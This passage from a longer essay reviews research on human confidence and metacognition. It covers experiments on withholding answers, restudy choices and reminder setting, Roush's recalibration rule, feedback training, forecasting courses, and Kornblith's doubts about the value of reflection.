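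The first Haifa experiment probably includes both kinds of withholding. Students' average confidence was 89 per cent in the answers they gave and 29 per cent in those they withheld. Many of the withheld answers must therefore have been guesses students made only because the first test required them to answer. Students had never believed these guesses, so withholding them did not change their beliefs.

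But the size of the penalty also affected which answers students withheld. A typical student who was 75 per cent confident of an answer would give it under the small penalty and withhold it under the large one. Koriat and Goldsmith had assigned students to the two groups at random, and everyone had rated their confidence before hearing about the money. The penalty gave students no new evidence about which answers were right. Unless belief itself depends on what is at stake, as some philosophers think, students facing the large penalty withheld answers they believed as strongly as the other group did. In Proust's terms, they may still have accepted these answers epistemically while declining to accept them strategically.

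The students also changed only 1.1 per cent of their answers between the two tests, and the changes were as likely to make an answer worse as better. Koriat and Goldsmith conclude that people can't easily improve what they retrieve from memory but can improve what they report.

Someone who withholds an answer has suspended judgement only if she also stops relying on that answer where no penalty applies. One could test this by asking the contestant, after she has passed, to plan an imaginary trip to see the Australian parliament. If she books a flight to Sydney without hesitating, she still believes that Sydney is the capital. Asking for her best guess would be a worse test, because people can guess "Sydney" without believing it. Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments included only questions of this second kind, so they measure the accuracy of what people say much better than the reliability of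 what they believe.

The accuracy of the answers a person gives can differ a great deal from the accuracy of their beliefs. Clara presumably believes all 100 of her answers, since her confidence never falls below 80 per cent. If a large penalty makes her withhold the 40 she is less sure of, 90 per cent of the answers she gives will be right, but only 70 per cent of her beliefs will be true. Ben is just as good at telling his right answers from his wrong ones, but he presumably doesn't believe the 40 that he thinks are more likely wrong than right. So 90 per cent of his beliefs about the questions are true, whether or not he withholds those 40 answers. His beliefs are more reliable than Clara's because he doubts those answers enough not to believe them.

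## Whether confidence causes what people do next

When the students in Haifa could skip questions, they gave nearly every answer they were confident of and withheld nearly every one they doubted. Koriat and Goldsmith (1998), in *The Role of Metacognitive Processes in the Regulation of Memory Performance*, point out that researchers have mostly just assumed that confidence causes such choices. Confidence might instead be an epiphenomenon, a by-product of mental processes that has no effects of its own. In that case, making someone's confidence more accurate would not make her beliefs more reliable.

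### Why a correlation between doubt and checking proves little

A hard question can make a person doubt her answer and check it, even if the doubt doesn't cause the checking. Slow recall could likewise make a quiz contestant both doubt an answer and search her memory again.

Researchers often try to solve this problem by comparing cases in which people are equally accurate. Paulewicz, Siedlecka and Koculak (2020), in *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition*, show that this may not remove the bias and can even introduce more. Accuracy depends on effort as well as difficulty. If people do equally well on hard and easy sets of questions, they probably worked harder on the hard set, and that effort may affect both how confident they feel and how willing they are to check their answers.

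A better method is to randomly assign people to conditions that produce different levels of confidence and see whether their behaviour differs too. Because assignment is random, the difficulty of the questions can't explain the result. But experimenters can only change confidence indirectly, for example by giving encouraging feedback, and Paulewicz and colleagues stress that such manipulations may also influence behaviour in other ways. A convincing experiment therefore has to change confidence without changing accuracy, and make such other effects unlikely.

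### Changing confidence while accuracy stays the same

In 2008, Janet Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn used an illusion about learning to test whether people's judgements of what they know affect what they choose to study. People studied some word pairs three times and others once. In a second round, these numbers were reversed, so people ended up knowing both groups about equally well. Their judgements of learning still favoured the pairs they had studied more in the first round, and they chose to restudy more of the pairs they wrongly thought they knew less well. In a second experiment, people made their judgements after a delay, and both the illusion and the bias in their choices disappeared.

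A third experiment used pairs of related words that are harder to recall in one order than in the other. For example, "kitten" brings "cat" to mind much more often than "cat" brings "kitten" to mind. People don't foresee this difference when they study, so they gave similar confidence ratings to pairs in both orders, even though they recalled the hard ones much less well. They again chose what to restudy in line with their ratings.

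Metcalfe and Finn conclude that what people believe they know directly influences what they choose to study. Their results clearly show that choices follow the same misleading cues as confidence, but don't quite show that the cues affect choices by changing confidence. Memories of the first round could have lowered a person's confidence rating for a pair and separately made her want to see it again.

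Other ways of changing confidence are less open to this objection. Volume makes no difference to how well people recall words, but they expect to remember loud words better than quiet ones and choose to restudy quiet words more often. The wording of a question can have a similar effect. People are less confident when asked how likely they are to forget a word pair than when asked how likely they are to remember it, and they then choose to restudy more pairs. The pairs and people's experience of studying them are the same in both cases.

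*Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (Desender, Boldt and Yeung, 2018) separated confidence from accuracy in a task where people judged whether the average colour of several shapes was closer to red or to blue. This is harder when the average is near the middle or when the shapes vary a lot in colour. The experimenters balanced these two kinds of difficulty so that people were equally accurate across conditions but less confident when the colours varied more. When 20 people could ask for more information before answering, they asked more often in the condition with lower confidence, and a preregistered replication with 50 people gave the same result. However, varied colours might encourage a second look for some other reason, such as a feeling that there is more to take in. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in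 Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), a brain signal that follows a decision and tracks confidence also predicted whether people would seek more information. This suggests that the brain has assessed the decision before the person asks for help, but it is still a correlation.

*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) describes an experiment in which Sam Gilbert and colleagues changed people's confidence through feedback and practice. People dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. A few circles briefly appeared in a colour, which meant they had to go to the side of the box with that colour when their turn came. People could try to remember this and earn ten points for each success, or they could immediately move the circle next to the correct side as a reminder and earn fewer points. Someone who gets 60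 per cent right from memory and 100 per cent with reminders should be indifferent between the two when each success with reminders earns six points, since 0.6 × 10 = 1 × 6.

Some people had easy practice and others difficult practice, with feedback worded either positively or negatively. Easy practice and positive feedback made people more confident in their memory without improving it, and they then set fewer reminders. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, the change in confidence accounted for a significant part of the change in reminders. Such an analysis can mislead if something else, such as a good mood after praise, influences both confidence and reminders. People in this task generally set more reminders than is best for their score, so an unjustified boost in confidence may have helped some of them.

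### A test without confidence ratings

In all these experiments, researchers asked people at some point how confident they were. Asking can itself change behaviour, as Liu and colleagues found with restudy choices. Loretani, Bédé and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* by not asking about confidence.

Loretani and colleagues showed 24 people a faint striped patch for a twentieth of a second, 192 times each. People reported whether the stripes were vertical or horizontal by using a mouse to click inside a circle on the left or right of the screen. The circle was large on half the trials and small on the other half, and the small circles required a more precise movement. After answering, people could ask to see the patch again. An earlier experiment by Sanchez and colleagues had found that people were more confident,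 but no more accurate, after the more precise movement. Loretani and colleagues therefore predicted that people would ask for a second look less often after small circles. People did so, at a rate of 0.46 compared with 0.53 after large circles. Accuracy was about the same overall, but at one of the three circle heights it was lower for small circles (68 per cent) than for large ones (76 per cent).

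Because nobody rated their confidence, the experiment can't show that confidence changed, only that people behaved as if it had. The figures of 0.46 and 0.53 also depend on an adjustment for how long each movement took, which could have created some of the difference. Movements took 916 milliseconds on average to small circles and 598 to large ones. If doubt slows people's hands a little, a movement of 750 milliseconds suggests little doubt when the circle is small, because it is fast for that size, but hesitation when the circle is large. Comparing movements of equal duration would then make people seem less doubtful after small circles even if circle size had no effect on doubt. Longer movements did go with more requests, as this explanation requires. Loretani and colleagues argue that the same pattern counts against another explanation, that people became more confident after small circles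 by using the extra time to gather evidence, because longer movements should then have gone with fewer requests.

None of these experiments is decisive, but they have different weaknesses. Praise may improve someone's mood, and varied colours may make people look again, but neither explains why rewording a question about a word pair changes what people want to study. The hypothesis that confidence affects what people do next explains all the results, whereas without it nearly every experiment needs a separate explanation.

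### When confidence changes and behaviour does not

Some experiments have changed people's confidence without changing what they do. In one, published in 2015, Ai Koizumi, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau strengthened the visual evidence for the right and wrong answers together, which made people more confident but no more accurate. People had to respond or hold back depending on what they saw, and the extra confidence did not make them better at this. The result counts against the idea that confidence improves self-control in general. It is only weak evidence about whether doubt leads people to check, because the task gave them no opportunity to check anything.

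Grinschgl and colleagues' null result is more relevant because their task had a similar purpose to Gilbert's. According to Ngai and Gilbert, people took three working memory tests and then received made-up feedback that they were above or below average, while a control group received none. The feedback changed their confidence in their working memory, but not how much they relied on memory when copying a pattern that they could look back at instead of memorising.

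The feedback may have been too general to matter. It compared people with others on different tests. Someone who thinks her memory is worse than average can still learn within a few glances how much of a pattern she can remember. In Gilbert's experiment, by contrast, people's confidence was about the task they were about to do. But this can't fully explain every null result. In a training study by Engeler and Gilbert, people learned to predict their performance on the reminder task more accurately, but then used reminders no better than an untrained group.

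People also have reasons to ignore their doubts. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* (2026) gives the example of someone who thinks she is unlikely to remember 40 of the 60 items she has studied. She can rate her memory without having to act on the rating, but choosing to restudy all 40 would commit her to a lot of work. She may also underestimate how much the work would help. Her confidence could therefore influence which items she picks without determining how many, and an experiment that measured only the number picked could miss this effect.

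### Effort as a source of confidence

Behaviour can also affect confidence. William James argued in 1884 that we are afraid of a bear because we run from it, rather than the reverse. Koriat, Ma’ayan and Nussinson (2006), in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition*, apply this idea to learning. They propose that students often give each item the time it seems to call for, and then judge it to be difficult because it took so long. The usual view is that students spend longer on difficult material because they judge that they haven't learned it yet.

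The two views make opposite predictions. If students keep studying a word pair to become surer of it, more time should leave them more confident, whereas if they treat the time as a sign of difficulty, it should leave them less confident. In the first experiment, 20 students studied 60 word pairs for as long as they wished and then rated their chance of recalling each one. The ratings averaged 67.6 per cent for pairs on which they had spent relatively little time and 43.9 per cent for those on which they had spent more. The students were right to treat effort as a bad sign, since about four months later they recalled 10.9 per cent of the quickly studied pairs and only 3.9 per cent of the others.

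This finding is open to the same objection as the usual view, since difficulty could cause both long study and low confidence. Koriat and colleagues acknowledge that the objection is hard to refute. When they adjusted for other students' ratings of how difficult each pair was, study time and confidence still had an average correlation of −0.24, but the adjustment could miss some of the difficulty because a pair can be hard for one student and not for another. Better evidence comes from experiments that control how much effort people make. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve times when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, although they had more examples. They apparently took the difficulty of recalling the last few as evidence that they were not very assertive.

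Koriat (2015), in *Knowing by Doing*, adds that the relevant cue is the feeling of effort, and that study time is only a good indicator of it. People seem to interpret the effort according to what they think caused it. Koriat and colleagues tested this by making some word pairs worth more than others. Students spent longer on the more valuable pairs and were more confident of remembering them, because the extra time reflected a decision to try harder. Among pairs of equal value, they were less confident of remembering those that took longer. Both directions of influence therefore operated in the same session.

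What people do can affect their confidence, which can then affect what they do next, all within a few seconds. For example, a quiz contestant searches her memory for the capital of Australia, and "Sydney" comes slowly. The slowness makes her doubt the answer, and the doubt makes her search again.

Koriat and colleagues' argument greatly weakens one kind of evidence for control, the correlation between low confidence and long study. Reviewers had found a clear preference for studying harder material in 35 of 46 published comparisons, but in many of those the long study may have come before the low confidence. The argument does not weaken the evidence from experiments in which confidence changed first, for example because of feedback, and people then chose whether to set a reminder.

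### Whether acting on confidence pays

If confidence influences behaviour, it should make people's beliefs more reliable when it is informative and they respond to it sensibly. Kornell and Metcalfe tested this in 2006 by honouring or overriding learners' choices. In one design, learners studied a list of word pairs and chose half to see again. Kornell and Bjork (2007) report that they mostly chose pairs they hadn't yet learned. Some learners then restudied the pairs they had chosen, while others had to restudy those they had rejected. Learners remembered more when the experimenters honoured their choices.

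This comparison is an easy test, because the learners whose choices were overridden spent their time on pairs they mostly knew already. Random selection would have been a harder test. Nelson, Dunlosky, Graf and Narens (1994) also used a harder comparison, with Swahili words and their English translations. A computer chose which words each person would restudy, based either on that person's own judgements of learning or on how difficult other people had found the words. People learned more when the computer used their own judgements, so these contained information about their individual knowledge that general difficulty did not. Most people who made their own choices did about as well as those whose judgements the computer followed.

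Studying whatever one feels least sure of isn't necessarily the best strategy. Metcalfe and Kornell, reviewing earlier work on study time, found no direct evidence that concentrating on the hardest items is best. Some items are so hard that a little more study makes no difference. When Kornell and Metcalfe made learners choose among items they didn't know, the learners picked the easiest and benefited from doing so.

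Control over how long to study each item has been less useful than control over which items to study. In Koriat and colleagues' second experiment, 20 students set their own pace and spent an average of 7.0 seconds on difficult word pairs and 3.8 on easy ones. Another 20 were each matched with one of these students and saw every pair for that student's average time. The students who set their own pace did not recall significantly more, and the gap in their recall between easy and difficult pairs was just as large. Their ratings showed that they expected to recall fewer of the difficult pairs even though they spent longer on them.

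New evidence can make acting on doubt more useful. When people in Loretani and colleagues' experiment asked to see the striped patch again, their first answer had been right 61 per cent of the time. After the second look, they correctly judged whether that answer was right 74 per cent of the time. They changed their minds about 57 per cent of their wrong answers but only 16 per cent of their right ones.

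### The harm done by a misleading signal

The same causal influence makes a person's beliefs less reliable when her confidence is misleading. Suppose a student knows 10 of 20 word pairs, has time to restudy 10, and has a 50 per cent chance of learning each unlearned pair she restudies. If she chooses at random, on average five of her choices will be unlearned and she will end up knowing 12.5 pairs. If she restudies the pairs she is least confident of, and those are exactly the ones she doesn't know, she will end up knowing 15 on average. But if she is most confident of exactly the pairs she doesn't know, she will restudy the 10 she already knows and learn no new ones.

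More generally, let c be the share of her choices that her confidence determines, with the rest made at random. Let m be how well her confidence picks out the unlearned pairs, from 1 for perfectly to −1 for perfectly backwards, with 0 for no better than chance. Then

expected number of pairs known = 12.5 + 2.5cm

A larger c increases the benefit when m is positive and the harm when m is negative. When m is zero, how closely she follows her confidence makes no difference. Koriat and Goldsmith's students followed their confidence closely even on deceptive questions, where it was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct.

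Misplaced confidence can also keep people from seeking the information that would correct it. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, studied this with 86 American students who diagnosed imaginary patients. One group received no medical information, a second studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third could consult the sheet throughout. For each patient, the students saw a first set of symptoms, chose one of four diseases and rated their confidence. They could then ask for a second set, and then a third.

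| | No sheet | Five minutes with the sheet | Sheet throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence minus accuracy at first diagnosis | 16 points | 28 points | 12 points |
| Asked for a second set of symptoms | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Asked for a third set | 45% | 33% | 61% |

The three groups were about equally accurate, so the students who had seen the sheet briefly were more confident without being better at diagnosis, and they asked for less information. Students were assigned to groups at random, but the sheet may have affected their requests in ways other than by changing their confidence. Those who kept it could look up any new symptom, which gave them another reason to ask for one. The comparison between the first two groups is fairer, but five minutes of study could still have made students feel they had done enough work, whatever they thought of their diagnosis.

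Stopping early did not make the students' diagnoses less accurate. In the first experiment, where everyone saw all three sets of symptoms, the later sets had not detectably improved the diagnoses. Hong and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that unjustified confidence reduces the search for information, but not that searching less made these students' beliefs less reliable. Stopping early does more harm when the later information is decisive. One of the imaginary patients had meningitis, and the first symptom was a fever. A student who confidently diagnosed influenza and asked for nothing more would not have learned about the vomiting, the swollen hands and feet or the poor circulation.

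## Whether monitoring can be improved

The more closely people follow misleading confidence, the more it harms them, so making their confidence more accurate should help. They can do this most simply by recording how confident they were of each answer and whether it was right. Clara, one of the test-takers described earlier, was 100 per cent confident of 60 answers and got 54 of them right. She was 80 per cent confident of another 40 and got 16 right. Once she knows this, she can say 90 per cent on her next quiz when she feels inclined to say 100, and 40 per cent when inclined to say 80.

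### Roush's recalibration rule

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush turned this idea into a general rule in 2009. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains it in terms of a person's calibration curve. For each level of confidence x, the curve gives the objective probability y that a claim q is true when she has that much confidence in it:

Pr(q | P(q) = x) = y

Here P is her confidence and Pr is objective probability. If she has confidence x and knows the value of y, then her new confidence should be

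P_new(q) = P(q | P(q) = x and Pr(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

The argument for the rule relies mainly on what David Lewis called the Principal Principle, that your confidence in a claim should match what you take its objective probability to be. Suppose Clara knows that she is 80 per cent confident of an answer, and that only 40 per cent of the answers she gives with that confidence are right. She can infer that this answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right, so she should lower her confidence to 40 per cent. The rule can also raise someone's confidence, if her record shows that she is usually underconfident. Roush also assumes that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and that people should revise them by conditionalization, the standard method for taking new information into account.

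Applying the rule to Clara's 100 answers gives these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.07 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Area under type 2 ROC curve | 0.79 | 0.79 |

She is now as well calibrated as Ben, but no better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. She still can't say which six of her 60 most confident answers are wrong, because the rule gives every answer in a group the same new number. The rule improves the ranking of a person's answers only if a more confident group of answers is right less often than a less confident group, in which case it reverses their order.

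Even so, Clara's beliefs could become as reliable as Ben's if her confidence in the 40 doubtful answers really falls and she stops believing them. But she may find it easier to change the number she reports than how sure she feels.

In 2015, Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz objected to a simpler rule than Roush's, on which a person's confidence should equal her expected reliability. In their example, Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton reasons correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. On the simpler rule, each should be 60 per cent confident of his or her own conclusion, which seems unfair to Anton. Roush's rule gives the same result if they were equally confident initially and have the same calibration curve. However, a rule that favoured Anton's conclusion wouldn't help Ana, who can't tell that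 she made the mistake.

### Which past judgements to count

Strictly, a calibration curve describes one person's confidence in one claim, but nobody has a record of answering the same question hundreds of times, so Clara has to rely on similar judgements. If she is 80 per cent confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, she could look at all her past quiz answers, only those about geography, or only those about capitals.

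A narrower category is more relevant but contains fewer answers, so its success rate is less certain. Clara got 16 of her 40 less confident answers right, but from so few answers her long-run rate could easily be anywhere from 25 to 55 per cent. If only five of the 40 were about capitals and she got one right, her rate for capitals would be 20 per cent, and one more right answer would have doubled it.

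Someone who adjusts her confidence based on her past results in a category of questions can make it less accurate if the category is too broad. In Dorst's experiment with American cities, people were overconfident on the hard pairs but underconfident on the easy ones. Someone who had seen only her results on hard pairs would learn to lower her confidence a great deal, and would then be far too doubtful about easy pairs. People also cannot easily put deceptive questions in a separate category, because, as Koriat found, these questions feel much like any others.

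The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that nobody could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of their own calibration curve, which shows how often they are right at each level of confidence. A person can still allow for this uncertainty. If she thinks it equally likely that answers like the one she has just given are right 40 per cent or 70 per cent of the time, her confidence should be the average, 55 per cent.

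A person who wants to check her calibration should write down her confidence at the time of each judgment. Ngai and Gilbert asked people to predict how well they would do on a memory task, then asked them after the task to recall their predictions. On average, people remembered their predictions as 5 to 9 points closer to their results than they had been. A calibration curve based on remembered confidence would therefore make a person look better calibrated than she is.

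### Training with feedback

Recalibration only changes the numbers people attach to their existing feelings. Training might also teach them to notice signs of error they had been missing, which would raise their sensitivity.

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, tested whether monitoring can be improved. They had 61 people judge which of two images was brighter and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. A computer adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone about 75 per cent correct. Over eight training sessions, 29 people earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the other 32 for the level of difficulty they reached. Afterwards, calibration had improved in the first group and worsened in the second. The improvement carried over to a memory task they had not trained on.

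The scoring rule treated the four ratings as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and scored each answer as 1 minus the squared error. Someone who is right 75 per cent of the time and always gives a rating of 2 will average 0.64. If she always gives a 3 instead, she will average 0.81, although her ratings still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The trained group's average confidence rose sharply in the first training session. But their metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′) also improved, and in Carpenter and colleagues' simulations an upward shift in ratings alone lowered it. They found no clear evidence for or against the improvement in efficiency carrying over to memory.

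Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the training had probably not improved monitoring. The trained group's efficiency had increased abruptly between the initial test and the first training session. From then until the last training session, it rose no more than the control group's. They identified two changes that could explain the abrupt increase. Training introduced rewards for accurate ratings, which the initial test had not offered. The meaning of the scale also changed. People would naturally take the lowest rating to mean a guess, with a 50 per cent chance of being right, but the scoring rule treated it as certainty of being wrong. The shift in confidence is also a plausible explanation, despite the simulations, because Xue and colleagues found that higher ratings can inflate meta-d′/d′.

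Rouy and colleagues then repeated the training with rewards in every session and a consistent scale. Efficiency did not improve, and the results were about six times as likely if the training had no effect as if it had one. This is only moderate evidence. They trained 18 people and compared them with the original study's control group, and the trainees' efficiency may have been too high at the start to improve much.

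In a much larger study, *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (2022), Haddara and Rahnev tested 518 people on perceptual tasks and told about half of them after each trial whether they had been right. Feedback again improved the calibration of their confidence but not their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. It also reduced bias in their answers but did not make them better at the task.

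Calibration can also improve very quickly. In a 1980 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. This is what one would expect if they were mainly learning to attach better numbers to the feelings of confidence they already had.

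Sensitivity can improve when people have better cues. In 1991 Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky had people study word pairs and predict, either immediately or after a delay, whether they would remember them later. The rank correlation (gamma) between predictions and later recall was 0.38 for the immediate predictions and 0.90 for the delayed ones. After a delay, people can try to recall the answer, and the result is much better evidence than how familiar the pair feels while it is still in mind. Students can use this without training by waiting before they decide what to study again.

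### Forecasters and reasons against one's answer

Some training teaches people to think differently about the question as well as about their confidence. From 2011, thousands of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project forecast political events in tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The organisers gave some of them, chosen at random, a course in probability that took less than an hour. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates and watch for common biases. In 2014 Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported that the course improved both calibration and resolution. Welton Chang and colleagues later found that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four years.

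The improvement in resolution doesn't show that the forecasters became better at monitoring themselves. A forecaster who looks up how often governments have fallen in similar crises has better evidence about whether this one will fall, so her forecasts should improve even if she understands her own mind no better. But her beliefs have become more accurate, and a habit of questioning her first impression may have led her to look for the evidence.

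People can also question an answer by looking for reasons against it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in 1980 with general-knowledge questions. People's confidence became more accurate when they wrote down a reason against their answer, but not when they wrote down a reason for it. Koriat's later self-consistency model may explain why. If the quiz contestant's considerations favour Sydney by five to two, finding another reason against it makes the split five to three, and her confidence should fall.

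Looking for contrary reasons can lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, so it could make people's calibration worse on easy tests, where they are often underconfident already. Asking for too many reasons can also backfire. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that people who had to think of ten ways a past event could have turned out differently saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than people who had to think of only two, apparently because ten were hard to find.

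Considering the opposite can improve judgements as well as confidence in them. In a 2009 study, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then to suppose that their first estimates were wrong, think about why, and make a second estimate. The average of the two estimates tended to be more accurate than the first, and the gain was larger than when people made two estimates without these instructions. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. People evaluated the studies more evenly if they asked themselves whether they would have judged the same methods the same way had the results been the opposite. Telling people to be fair and unbiased had little effect.

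### Whether better confidence leads to better decisions

Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, gave people nine practice trials on the task with coloured circles described earlier. Before each trial, they predicted how well they would do, and afterwards they learned whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. The training improved people's calibration but did not change how they used reminders.

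Ngai and Gilbert repeated the experiment with 164 people, using a more sensitive version of the task and a £1 bonus for those who scored in the top half, which they hoped would discourage people from setting reminders just to avoid the effort of remembering. Five practice trials with predictions and feedback improved both confidence and decisions. Given their actual accuracy, people without this training should on average have switched to reminders when each success with a reminder earned more than 6.7 points, but they switched at 5.1. Trained people should have switched at 7.1 and did so at 6.3, so their average bias was roughly half as large.

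A second experiment, with 416 people, tested which part of the training mattered. All four groups did the same practice trials:

| Training during practice | Average error in confidence before the main task | Average error in switching point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 percentage points | 2.42 points |
| Predictions only | 28.2 | 2.29 |
| Predictions and actual scores | 17.5 | 1.86 |
| Predictions, scores and a statement of over- or underconfidence | 19.4 | 1.99 |

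Making predictions without feedback did not improve people's confidence before the task or their use of reminders. Telling them their scores improved both. Also telling them they had been overconfident or underconfident made no further difference, perhaps because adults can work that out themselves.

These results are weaker than they look. Ngai and Gilbert had planned to measure the average direction of people's errors, and on that measure neither confidence nor reminder use improved. The group with the full training had the largest average bias towards reminders. The table instead shows the size of each person's error regardless of direction, an analysis they had not registered in advance. This is arguably the better measure, because good training should make some people more confident and others less, and these changes cancel out in an average. But the improvement in decisions was small,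 and even the most successful group's error was about three quarters of the untrained group's.

The training taught people roughly how many circles they could remember in a trial, but not which ones they would forget. Knowing the number was useful here because people had to choose between memory and reminders for a whole trial at once. Someone deciding which appointments to put in her diary would also need sensitivity.

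### Whether asking for confidence changes performance

In Ngai and Gilbert's experiment, stating a prediction did not by itself make people better at judging themselves. Asking people how confident they are could still improve their performance on a task, by leading them to think more carefully. Leckie, MacCann and Double (2026), in *Metacognitive Monitoring Predicts and Enhances Emotion Management Knowledge*, gave 200 people descriptions of 18 emotionally difficult situations. In one, a man's friends rarely contact him after he moves to another city. Participants chose the best of four responses to each situation, and their score depended on how many experts had chosen the same one. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also rated their confidence after each answer. They averaged 10.96 points, compared with 10.33 for the others.

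The effect was small, at 0.28 standard deviations, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). People who rated their confidence did not take significantly longer to answer, so extra time probably doesn't explain the effect. Because each rating came after the answer, it could not have improved that answer directly. Perhaps people chose more carefully because they knew a rating was coming, or because earlier ratings had made them more aware of their doubts. The test measures whether people can recognise good advice, not whether they manage their own emotions well.

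Asking people to report their confidence can also make them perform worse. *Reporting confidence decreases response and change-of-mind accuracy in a perceptual decision task* describes a visual task in which people gave an initial answer and then a final one. Those who had to report their confidence were less accurate, and their changes of mind were less accurate too. Rating confidence may help when thinking again improves the answer, and interfere when the evidence is a brief impression that fades during the rating. That would explain both results, but neither experiment tested it.

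### How far improvements transfer and how long they last

Clara's new calibration curve will help her only on quizzes like those she has already taken, unless training also teaches her something more general. In Carpenter and colleagues' study, people who practised only with images also became better calibrated on a memory task. But both tasks used the same four ratings, so people may have carried over a new way of using the scale. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that their training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others.

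Training may also work differently for children. *The role of metacognitive experience* (Kolloff, Ger and Roebers, 2025) describes a six-session programme in which children aged 7 and 8 became better at monitoring their memory when they received feedback on their confidence, but not when they were told only whether their answers were right. In another study, feedback on confidence helped six-year-olds recognise their mistakes, but they remained highly confident of about 70 per cent of their wrong answers.

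Little is known about how long the gains last. Ngai and Gilbert's participants were still better calibrated at the end of the experiment, but the experiment ended soon after the training. The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence of a longer effect, because its forecasters took a short course and then made predictions over many months. But they also kept practising and could see how their forecasts turned out, so their results don't show how long the benefit would last without further feedback.

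Outside experiments, feedback often comes too late to help much. Ngai and Gilbert point out that people may decide whether to set a reminder days or weeks before they find out whether they needed one, and by then they may misremember how confident they were. Someone who sets the reminder may never find out whether she would have remembered without it.

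## Whether self-examination can correct bias

Feedback helps people correct mistakes that come to light, such as wrong quiz answers, but biased judgements often don't, so a person has to find them by examining herself. Her bias may affect that examination too. Suppose a manager prefers one job applicant to another partly because of their names. If she asks herself whether she is being fair, her favourite's good points may come to mind more easily than the other applicant's, leading her to conclude that her preference is fair.

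Descartes and Mill both recommended critical reflection as a way to improve one's beliefs. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers have greatly overrated it.

### Kornblith's case against reflection

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A way of forming beliefs has epistemic value only if it reliably leads to the truth.
2. Reflection relies on processes such as memory, introspection and reasoning, which can be as unreliable as the processes that produced the belief.
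3. A belief therefore doesn't become more reliable just because someone has reflected on it. The reflection has to be good at finding mistakes.
4. Psychological evidence suggests that it isn't. People often misidentify their reasons, and reflecting tends to make them surer of what they already think.
5. Reflection therefore has much less epistemic value than philosophers have supposed.

Many philosophers reject the first step. Ambardekar (2024) notes in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* that some value reflection because it makes people responsible for their beliefs, whether or not it makes those beliefs more reliable. But leverage concerns reliability, so we can accept the first step here.

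Kornblith supports the third step with a regress argument. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman, who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought the belief unjustified because Norman himself has no reason to think it true. Kornblith replies that if Norman must check his clairvoyance before he may trust it, he must also check the reflection he uses to do so, then check that check, and so on without end. If he may trust his reflection unchecked because it is in fact reliable, he may trust his clairvoyance for the same reason.

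Reflection can still help even if it is no more reliable than the impressions it checks. Suppose a woman's first impressions answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and so does her reflection. If their errors are independent, the two agree on 68 per cent of questions, and 94 per cent of those shared answers are right. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every question, but only 80 per cent of the answers are right. The agreement would probably reassure her in both cases. So the value of reflection depends on how much its errors overlap with the errors it is supposed to catch, which is a question for psychology.

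In a well-known 1977 report, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left, but explained their choices by the knit or the workmanship. In an older experiment by Norman Maier, people who solved a problem with the help of a hint didn't mention the hint, and said the answer had just dawned on them. Kornblith infers that when people reflect on why they believe something, they often assess reasons that played no part in forming the belief.

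Ambardekar argues that people can correct a biased belief without knowing why they hold it. In his example, a detective suspects a butler because of a racial prejudice the detective is unaware of. If the detective asks himself what his reasons are, he will invent respectable ones. But if he goes through the evidence again, he might notice that the butler's employer planted some of it, and correct his belief without ever learning that it came from prejudice.

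The example shows that correction is possible, which is all Ambardekar claims for it. The correction works because some physical evidence is unaffected by the prejudice. The manager is worse off if she relies mainly on her impression of the two interviews, because the names may have influenced that impression, and going over it again won't remove their influence.

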